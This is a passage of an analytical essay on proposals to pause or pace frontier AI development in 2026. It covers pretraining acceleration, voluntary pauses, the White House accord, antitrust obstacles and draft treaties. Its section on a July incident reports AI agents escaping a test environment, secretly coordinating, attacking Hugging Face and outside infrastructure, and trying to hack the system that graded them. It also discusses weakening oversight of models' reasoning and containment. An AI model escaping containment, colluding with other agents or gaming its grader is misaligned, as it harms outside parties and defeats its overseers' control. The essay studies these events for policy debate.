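One person who replied to Belrose's essay on LessWrong said the crux was whether other countries would join a pause. Belrose had argued that advocates of a pause have the burden of proof because governments don't pause most new technologies. The same person disagreed, arguing that most technologies have practically no chance of causing a catastrophe. On another site, a critic commenting on *AI pause will likely backfire* defended a pause as a stop-gap until stronger international regulation was in place. Belrose answered that nobody could assume a pause would lead to such regulation. She also opposes a global pause because she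 thinks the institutions needed to enforce it could become a permanent tyranny.

Her predictions about evasion are plausible for a long pause in a few countries. They are less persuasive for a slowdown among the handful of developers who can afford frontier training, because an illegal laboratory could not easily get enough compute to replace them. A rival government could get that much compute, so the argument about China matters much more than the argument about rogue companies.

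### Why Amodei changed his answer

In 2023, Amodei agreed with Belrose that researchers needed better models to study. The models of that time could not act coherently as agents or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. He compares learning about alignment from them to studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". By September 2026, he thought current models were "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what goes wrong.

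This keeps Belrose's point about feedback but makes it a question of timing. If researchers need models that fail in the ways that matter, a pause becomes useful only once such models exist. But next year's models will presumably teach researchers even more, so the argument needs a reason not to wait for them. Amodei's reason is that the danger is now rising quickly. He cites the incident OpenAI disclosed in July and the faster progress that has come from using AI to build AI.

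Pachocki warns that monitoring a model's written reasoning is becoming less effective, which suggests another reason to study today's models now. If he is right, researchers might learn more about how a model thinks from a month studying current models than from a month studying their more capable successors.

### The July incident

The agents that left OpenAI's test environment were not meant to communicate with one another. According to *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, a Spanish-language page that repeats the investigators' summary, about 1,200 of them found a way to do so and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted several days. The agents also compromised some of OpenAI's infrastructure.

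For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR researchers and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI trying to understand why the agents had behaved as they did. One of them later described the episode in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* as a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

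Nobody was hurt, and Amodei says the economic damage was minimal. He is more worried about how the agents behaved. They attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that graded them. He thinks a group with the same faults and greater abilities could have done catastrophic damage. He fears that within six to twelve months, such a group could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. This is his personal forecast, and he does not show how he arrived at it.

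The agents did not try to manipulate people, although they broke almost every other principle, according to Pachocki's account as reported by the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn in *RSI真的来了*. He uses the case to illustrate how rewarding good behaviour during training, one of the two main ways of aligning AI, works in situations that the training covered but can fail in unfamiliar ones. The other way is to rely on the decent values a model absorbs from human writing. This can fail when developers train the model very hard to solve difficult problems, because it learns to rationalise whatever helps it succeed.

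The incident supports Amodei's claim that there is now something worth studying. It is evidence against Belrose's hope that good behaviour in training would generalise well, but it supports her view that researchers learn most from capable systems, since a weaker model could not have failed in this way. It also shows that studying capable models can endanger people outside the laboratory. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI developers can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and that researchers do not expect better security alone to solve the problem.

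Amodei points out that other developers, including Anthropic, have had similar but less serious incidents, so he doesn't see all this as one company's mistake.

### How much progress has sped up

The most striking evidence of faster progress comes from pretraining. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so a lower figure is better. In November 2026, Pachocki published OpenAI's record on this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Publishing it would help competitors, but he wanted developers to have a shared basis for pacing.

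Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

AI research assistants are one possible explanation. Constantin (2026) reports in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* that OpenAI's median researcher made only modest use of coding agents at the start of the year, but was using more than $600 worth of AI a day by mid-August.

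The forum user gw (2026) prefers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*. After failing to scale up pretraining for about two years, OpenAI solved the problem and applied all the research it had accumulated in that time at once, with plenty of unused compute available. OpenAI's president described the model released around the time of the break as the combined result of two years of research.

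If gw is right, the acceleration is partly a real example of an overhang. One part of OpenAI's progress stalled, even though the company had not paused, and gains came quickly after ideas and chips had accumulated. This would support Belrose's warning about jumps. It would also mean that the recent pace should fade once OpenAI has used up this backlog, whereas an acceleration caused by AI doing research could continue or grow. The data so far don't show which is happening.

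Pretraining is also only part of what makes a model capable. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded by publishing Anthropic's own curve and noted that the measure ignores the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Broader capability indices do not show the same sudden break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers hypothesised on 5 December that this is because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

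Those broader measures do show a smaller acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three of the four measures it examined. Reasoning models seemed to be responsible, since they brought a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

METR found that progress at Anthropic had become about twice as fast, and guessed that this was mostly because of AI. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, points out that Anthropic's training compute was growing no faster than before. This counts against the view that extra research labour is almost useless without faster growth in compute, though a shortage of compute could still limit much larger gains. A pause that froze the supply of chips but left AI agents free to do research might therefore not stop progress.

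In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Nostalgebraist suggests that the second acceleration could be the result of Anthropic adopting reasoning training a year later, rather than of AI research assistants. Earlier in 2026, Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, also thought that AI was making researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration.

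I find the evidence that progress has sped up convincing, but the evidence that AI is the main cause only moderately strong. The cause matters less for judging the value of extra time than for predicting how much faster progress will get. Whether the faster pace comes from AI or from stored-up ideas, safety researchers have had less time to study each level of capability than they would have had at the 2024 pace.

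### How much time is enough

Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to work on alignment. This assumes that current models already show the important failures, and that what developers learn from them will still apply to much stronger systems. On that view, alignment is a hard engineering problem that steady study can solve. Amodei believes it is possible to build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it concluded otherwise.

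Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project think that making the risk very small will take many years. They do not believe that anyone is a year or two away from knowing, with high confidence, how to align a superintelligence. They think learning to fix the faults of present models is not enough, because a superintelligence might fail in ways that no weaker system has. They would pause AI research as soon as possible so that developers can learn how to build a superintelligence safely before anyone builds one.

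Some of this disagreement could be about how low the risk needs to be. Suppose it is 20% now and safety research halves it every year. It would fall to 5% after two years, but getting below 1% would take more than four years, and getting below 0.1% nearly eight. Someone could therefore accept Amodei's claim about a year or two and still think that making the risk very small would take much longer. But Lifland reads Amodei's November essay as implying that an American slowdown alone could probably make the risk very small, so they also seem to disagree about how quickly alignment research will progress. If the risk fell by only 10% a year, it would still be 16% after two years, and getting below 1% would take about 28 years.

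The mathematician Olle Häggström gives no number of years, but compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He says the only sensible course is to stop the car, whereas Amodei's first essay proposed slowing to about 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström revised the figure to 85 after Anthropic promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. He calculates that these waits would add only 84 days, even with six more generations of models before the point of no return and no progress during the waits.

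Häggström's position depends on the belief that nobody can tell how close the danger is. If developers could measure whether a model was safe, they could slow down as the danger got closer. Without such a measure, any speed might be too fast, which is a strong reason not to trust a timetable fixed in advance. But developers who stop also need to know what would make it safe to start again, and they may not learn that just by waiting. Stopping makes most sense if people use the time to develop better ways of measuring danger, or if they are willing to give up on superintelligence altogether, an option Häggström explicitly includes.

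### What AI-assisted safety research would change

All these estimates are in calendar years, but with AI's help, more research could get done each year. Suppose that aligning superintelligence would take people ten years without help. If AI did 90% of the work ten times as fast, the job would take 1.9 years, close to Amodei's estimate. If AI could do only half of it at that speed, people would still need five years for the other half, and the whole job would take five and a half.

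The share of safety research that AI can take over probably depends on how easily people can check the results. The Claude agents that outperformed human researchers on a safety problem in April had a clear score to improve, and people had chosen the problem. It is much harder to score an argument that a future superintelligence will remain honest. A misaligned AI might also produce research that looked convincing but didn't mention a serious flaw. Lifland considers developers' plans to use AI for safety research vague, and says the AI Futures Project's estimate already accounts for them.

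Pachocki relies on those plans more heavily. Mowshowitz concludes from *An Alien Mind* that Pachocki is ultimately counting on automated alignment researchers, even though he also wants to slow down. According to Wallstreetcn, Pachocki says OpenAI has no satisfactory theory of how intelligence generalises and is unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI.

If current models can do most alignment research, developers could stop improving capabilities and use the same models and compute for that research. A year or two might then achieve a great deal. If the research needs more powerful models, stopping now could leave the central problem unsolved for a very long time. But to continue, developers would have to build those models before they had a theory of alignment, and decide how far to trust the models' answers without a theory to check them against.

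## Proposals to slow down together and what has come of them

Few developers are far enough ahead of their rivals to slow down much on their own, so most proposals for a slowdown try to bind several companies or countries at once. A workable proposal has to specify whom it binds, what they must do, how others could check that they comply, and what happens if they don't, though few proposals have got as far as the last point.

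### Two public appeals

The March 2023 letter asked all developers to pause training of models stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if developers did not agree quickly. The letter was not binding, and CBS News' *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban* notes that no major AI company heeded it. Elon Musk, its most prominent signatory, was quietly founding a competing AI company at the time.

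Signatories of the 30-word statement of October 2025 wanted much more than a six-month pause. They called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The prohibition would have no fixed end date and would lift only when these conditions were met, but the statement didn't specify who would judge that. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed it, said it was not a ban in the usual sense but a demand for adequate safety measures.

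The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Steve Bannon, Susan Rice and Prince Harry. Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, wrote to the heads of all the major American developers but didn't expect them to sign. He hoped to stigmatise the race until the US government stepped in. No government had enacted the prohibition by December 2026. Within a year of the statement, however, the developers' employees were asking the US government for help with a milder measure.

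### What the employees asked for

The people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing down AI development, which they said the world lacked. They did not ask any company to slow down. In Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Peter Wildeford, who had talked to many of the signatories, says they wanted the option to pause rather than a pause itself.

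They also had different slowdowns in mind. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming "intelligence explosion", in which AI gets ever better at creating better AI, to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, and wanted to slow the race towards it. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes Dean Ball, another signatory, as wanting a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's". If AI research were about to speed up tenfold, limiting the speedup to fivefold would count as pacing in Ball's sense, though it would feel like a great acceleration to everyone else.

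Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, commented in *Pacing the Frontier* that the idea works only if it is international, and that doing it badly could make things worse. John Schulman of Thinking Machines signed partly so that everyone would know that everyone else saw a possible need to coordinate. That shared knowledge is useful if the race is a stag hunt. Schulman also wanted developers to start designing the mechanisms themselves, before the government got involved.

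In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, five state legislators called on developers to set up a pacing framework immediately (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). The developers would negotiate it jointly, and third parties would be able to verify it. The legislators, who had led the passage of safety laws in New York, Illinois and California, appealed to the companies because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act. They did not explain how competitors could lawfully negotiate such a framework.

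### Amodei's September plan

Of the three steps Amodei proposed in his September essay, a company could take only the first on its own. Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators, such as METR, roughly the access that employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Anthropic committed to this at once and asked governments to require it of other developers. By late November, according to Amodei, Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators.

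Evaluators could make a later limit enforceable, though they do not slow anything down themselves. If a company promises not to use a new model for research, outsiders can't tell whether it is keeping the promise, but someone inside with access to the records of which models are running which jobs could.

The other two steps would directly affect the speed of AI development. In the first, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". In the second, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they could verify compliance. Amodei gave no figure for the limits and proposed no penalty for exceeding them, and he acknowledged that some kinds of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support.

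### The White House accord

The government's response seventeen days later was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its signatories were Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and deployment. It also makes sure that they do not hack into other systems.
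2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The fourth layer addresses a real weakness. On the day of the signing, Basu recounts, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee that heard such warnings directly could overrule the executives.

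The accord is weaker on enforcement. According to the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, each company is to "partner with" an auditor, which suggests companies can choose their own auditors. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. It also sets no limit on speed, so in Gan's model the companies would have as much reason to race as before.

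The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks treated it as sufficient, writing that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

### Pauses that companies chose themselves

The actual interruptions to frontier training came from companies acting alone. Altman said the July breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios. OpenAI also deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model involved and restricted researchers' access to it.

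On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training that strengthens whatever behaviour scores well (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*). It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says that its frontier training now has no live internet access and that its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

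These pauses were responses to failures and gave OpenAI time to repair its containment, but a couple of weeks is too short to learn much about why a model tries to get out. It is also unclear whether OpenAI's own rules required the pauses or the company chose to pause. Nolan reports that several outside experts thought the July breach might have reached the "critical" level in OpenAI's safety policy, at which the company had promised to stop development until it had better controls. OpenAI had not confirmed this when Nolan wrote at the end of July.

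Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. The delay was not a response to an incident. Amodei said Anthropic would wait longer if necessary. The company will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable.

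Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. In the comments on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader wonders whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replies that a sham pause after such a public announcement would be so egregious that somebody inside would expose it. A third thinks Anthropic gave up more than pretraining time, because it is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. Embedded evaluators could settle the question if they were free to publish what they saw.

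### What Amodei would put into law

In November, Amodei outlined a federal law that would bind every frontier developer in the United States. In the passages Lifland quotes, a company would have to assess the risks each time it began training a frontier model or using one internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the models. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory.

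The government could also block a model's release, or its training and use inside the company, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Control over internal use matters because a developer can use its best model for AI research long before releasing it. Amodei wants a defined procedure for these decisions so that they are not arbitrary or secretive.

Nolan writes that the Trump administration restricted frontier models over the summer with few published rules. Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. So the federal government can already hold back a model, although these orders restricted who could use the models and not the companies' research.

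The speed limit in the outline is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. During that time, a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve its successors and would have to keep using an older model for its research.

The company would lose Häggström's full 84 days only if research stopped altogether during each 14-day wait. If it kept using the old model, and that model did research half as fast as the new one, the company would lose seven days per wait, or 42 days over six generations of models. If the old model were 70% as fast, the company would lose only about 25 days in total.

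Lifland gives estimates from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, with the waiting period applied throughout the period of rapid progress:

| Length of the wait | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of very wide ranges. The estimates for the longer wait also assume that it begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous. A law that covered only "significantly greater" capabilities would give companies a reason to advance in steps too small to count.

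Amodei's last principle is pacing itself, in which the government would stop companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. Lifland would instead cap the compute that companies may spend on AI research. An inspector can count compute, but whether safety has kept up is a contested judgement that the present science of risk assessment can't settle. The drawback of a cap is that it stays the same whether the models turn out to be safe or dangerous, unless somebody makes that same judgement to change it.

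The federal law would be a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and obeying it would not protect a company from being sued for harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with both points, but adds that liability alone gives companies too little incentive to avoid disasters, because a company can't pay more than it owns and after a large enough catastrophe nobody would be left to sue.

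### The proposals compared

The table includes a draft treaty between governments, which a later part of this section describes.

| Proposal | Whom it binds | What they do | How others check | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of March 2023 | All developers, if they agree | Stop training models stronger than GPT-4 for six months | Left open | Governments impose a moratorium |
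| Statement of October 2025 | Everyone | Build no superintelligence until scientists and the public are satisfied | Left open | Left open |
| Employees' statement, July 2026 | Nobody | The US government supports work on tools for pacing | The tools would include ways to check | Nothing |
| Amodei's plan, September 2026 | Anthropic at first, then other companies and governments | Admit evaluators, then limit speed | Embedded evaluators | Left open |
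| White House accord, September 2026 | Six companies | Set up four layers of control, with no limit on speed | Internal team, outside auditor, board committee | No legal penalty |
| OpenAI's pauses, August to October 2026 | OpenAI | Stop some training for two weeks, then stop training and evaluating its best models for 11 days | OpenAI's own account | Nothing |
| Anthropic's measures, November 2026 | Anthropic | Wait 14 days before using new models for capabilities research; delay one pretraining run by at least six weeks | Embedded evaluators, if they have the access and may report | Damage to its reputation |
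| Amodei's outline for a law, November 2026 | All frontier developers in the US | Undergo testing, wait 60 to 90 days, meet safety conditions at capability thresholds | Evaluators, licensed testers, government | The government blocks training, use or release |
| Draft treaty | The United States, China and their partners | Limit the scale of training and ban dangerous research | Tracking chips and how people use them | Governments have to enforce it |

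Only the law and the treaty would set a speed limit that a company could not drop when it became inconvenient, and neither exists yet.

### Why companies can't simply agree

Any company can legally slow down by itself, but if it agrees with its competitors to do so, American antitrust law may treat the agreement like one between manufacturers to restrict output. Courts rule the most clear-cut agreements of this kind illegal outright. They judge others under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition.

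A good motive is a weak defence in antitrust cases. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned competitive bidding and argued that the ban protected the public from unsafe work. An expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the case arguably prevents agencies from weighing safety against a loss of competition at all.

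By 21 September, nine days after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google publicly endorsed pacing, AI users in Florida and California had filed an antitrust suit against the four companies. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports the claim that the endorsements amounted to an illegal agreement. According to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the alleged victims are paying subscribers, who would get slower progress for their money. Four chief executives praising the same idea on the same day is not obviously an agreement, but the plaintiffs would have better evidence if the companies went on to negotiate a limit on the pace of development.

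AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption to slow down together. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

Most of the antitrust experts consulted by the Chamber also opposed an exemption, but many would welcome guidance. The Justice Department can issue a business review letter, which tells companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan, and the Federal Trade Commission can give an advisory opinion. One expert warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller thinks developers can already legally do more joint safety work than the debate suggests. They probably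 have the most freedom to share tests and incident reports, which do not restrict what anyone can sell.

A legal limit on the pace of AI development avoids most of the difficulty, because a company that obeys the law is not conspiring with anyone. Competitors may also generally lobby together for such a limit. One of the Chamber's experts, who opposed any exemption, likewise called for regulating frontier AI in advance.

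On 12 November, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*). They are relying on California's laws against unfair business practices and on the company leaders' own warnings about danger. Four of the five defendants also face a separate lawsuit for agreeing to slow down.

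If the non-profits won, an injunction would bind all five companies without any agreement between them, and courts could punish any that disobeyed. But the judge would have to decide which models counted as the most advanced and what would allow work to resume, questions that the companies, evaluators and legislators have not yet answered. An American injunction would also not bind developers in China.

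### How progress can stay hidden

A lawful agreement would still fail if the parties could cheat unnoticed. Fudenberg and Koh found that restraint between rivals tends to collapse when they see each other's progress too late. It therefore matters which kinds of progress they can see.

Large pretraining runs are the easiest to monitor because they occupy many chips for a long time. Outsiders would find it much harder to see whether a company is using a finished model for research during a waiting period. Better methods are harder still to track, since researchers can discover them in small experiments and take what they learned to another company. A rule about pretraining is therefore relatively easy to check, but it leaves most progress untouched. A rule about research would slow progress more, but enforcing it requires inspectors inside the company.

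A government could plausibly place inspectors inside its own country's AI developers, because it can require access and punish obstruction. But the United States and China are unlikely to give each other's inspectors the same access as employees at their leading developers, particularly when the models can break into computers. International proposals therefore depend heavily on chips, which are physical objects that governments can count.

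### Treaties that would limit development

Lifland calls a draft international agreement Plan S. It would stop governments and companies from building superintelligence prematurely. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limited the scale of AI training and banned dangerous research, while people kept access to current, safe AI. Because members would not trust each other, they would track AI chips and verify their use.

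The limit on training is a maximum number of arithmetic operations. Suppose the limit were 10^25 and each chip performed 10^15 operations a second. A data centre with 10,000 chips would reach the limit in about 12 days, while a hidden group of 100 chips would need more than three years. Inspectors therefore wouldn't have to find every chip if they could account for all the large collections.

But the protection weakens as methods improve. If researchers halved the computing needed for a given result each year, after seven years the 100 hidden chips could do in about nine days what once took them three years. The agreement therefore has to restrict research as well as training, but a notebook or a small experiment is much harder to find than a data centre. The members could also lower the limit as methods improved, although this would gradually restrict more harmless uses.

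The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* proposes an international effort to pace frontier AI development as part of a wider set of policies. The group's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when AIs above a given level of capability are developed, in one country or worldwide. Plan A puts international coordination before serious domestic regulation, but the group now thinks it may be good to start domestically.

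Lifland favours an immediate pause, which goes further than starting with regulation and is partly meant to show China that the United States is serious. American negotiators would then try very hard to get a deal such as Plan A or Plan S. If the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind, while the government tried to slow China down.

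This order uses up America's lead before any agreement is signed. StanislavKrym quotes Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, while the first agreement to limit American and Soviet strategic weapons took two and a half years to negotiate. China could prolong the talks until it caught up. Lifland's fallback is meant for this situation, but it works only if American officials recognise in time that China is not negotiating seriously. But a government that keeps racing while asking its rival to stop is not very convincing.

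### Whether the plans protect the leading companies

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Their article, published in Washington Monthly, is one of the harsher criticisms of the companies' motives. There is a real basis for suspicion, because the leading companies would keep their lead if they all slowed down together. Amodei himself says one advantage of coordinated pacing is that developers could do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

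How much a plan protects the largest companies depends on its form. An antitrust exemption would let them decide in private how much to compete, and they might be tempted to discuss more than safety. Compulsory evaluators and risk assessments would burden a small developer more than Google. By contrast, a limit that applies only to the most capable models would leave smaller companies free to catch up.

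Some of Amodei's requests would also be expensive for Anthropic. He wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they have followed the rules, and he wants states to be free to impose stricter ones. A company interested only in keeping competitors out would have little reason to ask for either. His support for tighter chip controls on China is easier to explain by self-interest, since Chinese models compete with Anthropic's. The charge of self-interest is strong against an exemption but fairly weak against a public law that leaves companies open to lawsuits, even if the same company asks for both.

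### Whether the industry should set its own pace

The political communication scholar Dave Karpf grants that Amodei is probably sincere. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that the company will revise them if they get in its way. He adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public. The company went public in November, less than two weeks before the second essay appeared.

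Karpf is most persuasive about embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks accept those supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Karpf points out that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. An evaluator who has the same skills, works in the same office and earns a fifth as much will eventually apply for a job there. If Anthropic's funders pay evaluators enough to prevent this, the evaluators are hardly independent. He expects something closer to Arthur Andersen, the accountancy firm that approved Enron's books, than to modern banking supervision.

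He also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. This is a serious problem for the September commitment in its voluntary form. It is less serious for the November outline, under which a company could not send the evaluators away and the government could act on what they found. Evaluators would still need income that didn't depend on the companies, such as a levy that a public agency collected and distributed.

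Karpf overstates his case when he writes that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself, since the September essay had already asked governments to make evaluators compulsory. His better point is that a company should not design the rules for its own supervision, however good its intentions. He quotes Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the commission could already do much more to hold AI companies responsible for harm. This would not require accepting Anthropic's plan, but liability applies after the harm is done, so it suits faulty products better than the risk of extinction.

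Legislators and regulators need technical knowledge that exists mostly inside AI companies, which gives those companies influence over the rules whether or not they write them. Evaluators who work inside the companies but answer to the government could reduce that dependence by giving officials a second source of information.

### Whether the steps are far too small

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, six weeks would be nearly half of its lead. Yet the AI Futures Project estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, so a measure can set back the company that takes it and still do very little for everyone else. The 14-day wait appears to achieve more for what the company gives up. Lifland estimates that it would delay danger by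 weeks if Anthropic kept it up, and also sees value in practising the technique before it has to work.

Mowshowitz thinks Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that careful work and moderate caution can make the risks very small. Much of the disagreement about how large the steps need to be comes from this claim, because if Amodei is right, waiting periods and better security could be most of what is needed.

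Defenders of small steps can answer that governments rarely create strong institutions all at once. An agency that had already enforced a 60-day wait would have inspectors, legal powers and some experience when it had to enforce a longer one. This is a good reason to pass a weak law soon, but only if there is time to strengthen it. On Amodei's own forecast, a group of misaligned agents might be able to take over computers across the internet by some time in 2027.

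Häggström objects most to Amodei recommending more for everyone than he will do alone. Amodei thinks a wait of 60 to 90 days is a promising rule for the industry, but Anthropic has adopted only 14 days. Häggström argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. Anthropic's implicit answer is that if it waited longer, it would lose its position at the frontier without stopping anyone else.

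## Whether a careful developer should be in the race

Anthropic wants to stay at the frontier because of an argument that is older than the company. The argument is that somebody will build powerful AI whether or not careful people take part, so it is better to have careful people at the frontier. There they can study the most capable models, set an example for other developers and get governments to listen to them.

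### From DeepMind to Anthropic

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010, and Legg soon afterwards called AI the greatest risk of the century. Google bought the company in 2014. Elon Musk, who had invested in DeepMind, did not trust Google with the technology. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to him that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that someone other than Google should do it first. Musk, Altman and several others founded OpenAI that December.

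Six years later, seven OpenAI employees led by Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela left to start Anthropic. Former employees told Nolan (*Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, 2026) that the group thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some added that Altman and Dario Amodei did not get on.

OpenAI and Anthropic each gave the company they distrusted a new competitor. Anyone who distrusts the leading developer can justify starting another company in the same way, but they can't all be right that they are the most careful. OpenAI's 2018 charter addressed this problem by committing the company to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project with similar values if it came close to building artificial general intelligence first. No developer has yet stopped competing with another for that reason.

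### How the race to the top is supposed to work

An early forum post, *My understanding of Anthropic strategy*, describes the company's original bet that although it might bring dangerous AI forward by months or even years, it could still do good if it brought a solution to alignment forward by more. The post adds that Anthropic would have to track carefully what it was accelerating and give up profit where necessary.

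Amodei's case now relies more on changing what other companies do. In his November essay, Amodei says that the race to the top does not mean building safe AI before someone else builds the unsafe kind. It works like this:

1. Anthropic adopts a responsible practice.
2. Some people choose to work there because of it, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down.
3. Once a few of them have done so, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice.

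Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect, he says, and other developers can use the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes.

Amodei is well placed to know what his recruits told other companies. But he does not name the practices or the companies, and a company can be interested in a practice without adopting it. Mowshowitz likes the method but points out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever it is known for, so a rival may get a false idea of what matters to the people it is trying to hire.

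The method should also work better for practices that candidates can easily see, such as publishing a safety policy. It's harder for them to see whether a company delays using a new model for its own research, which may matter more.

There is some evidence that customers respond too. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (March 2026) reported that Anthropic's app had risen to the top of Apple's download chart in the days after the company stood up to the Pentagon. But the dispute was highly publicised, and a few days of downloads are weak evidence of whether businesses will pay more for a carefully tested model.

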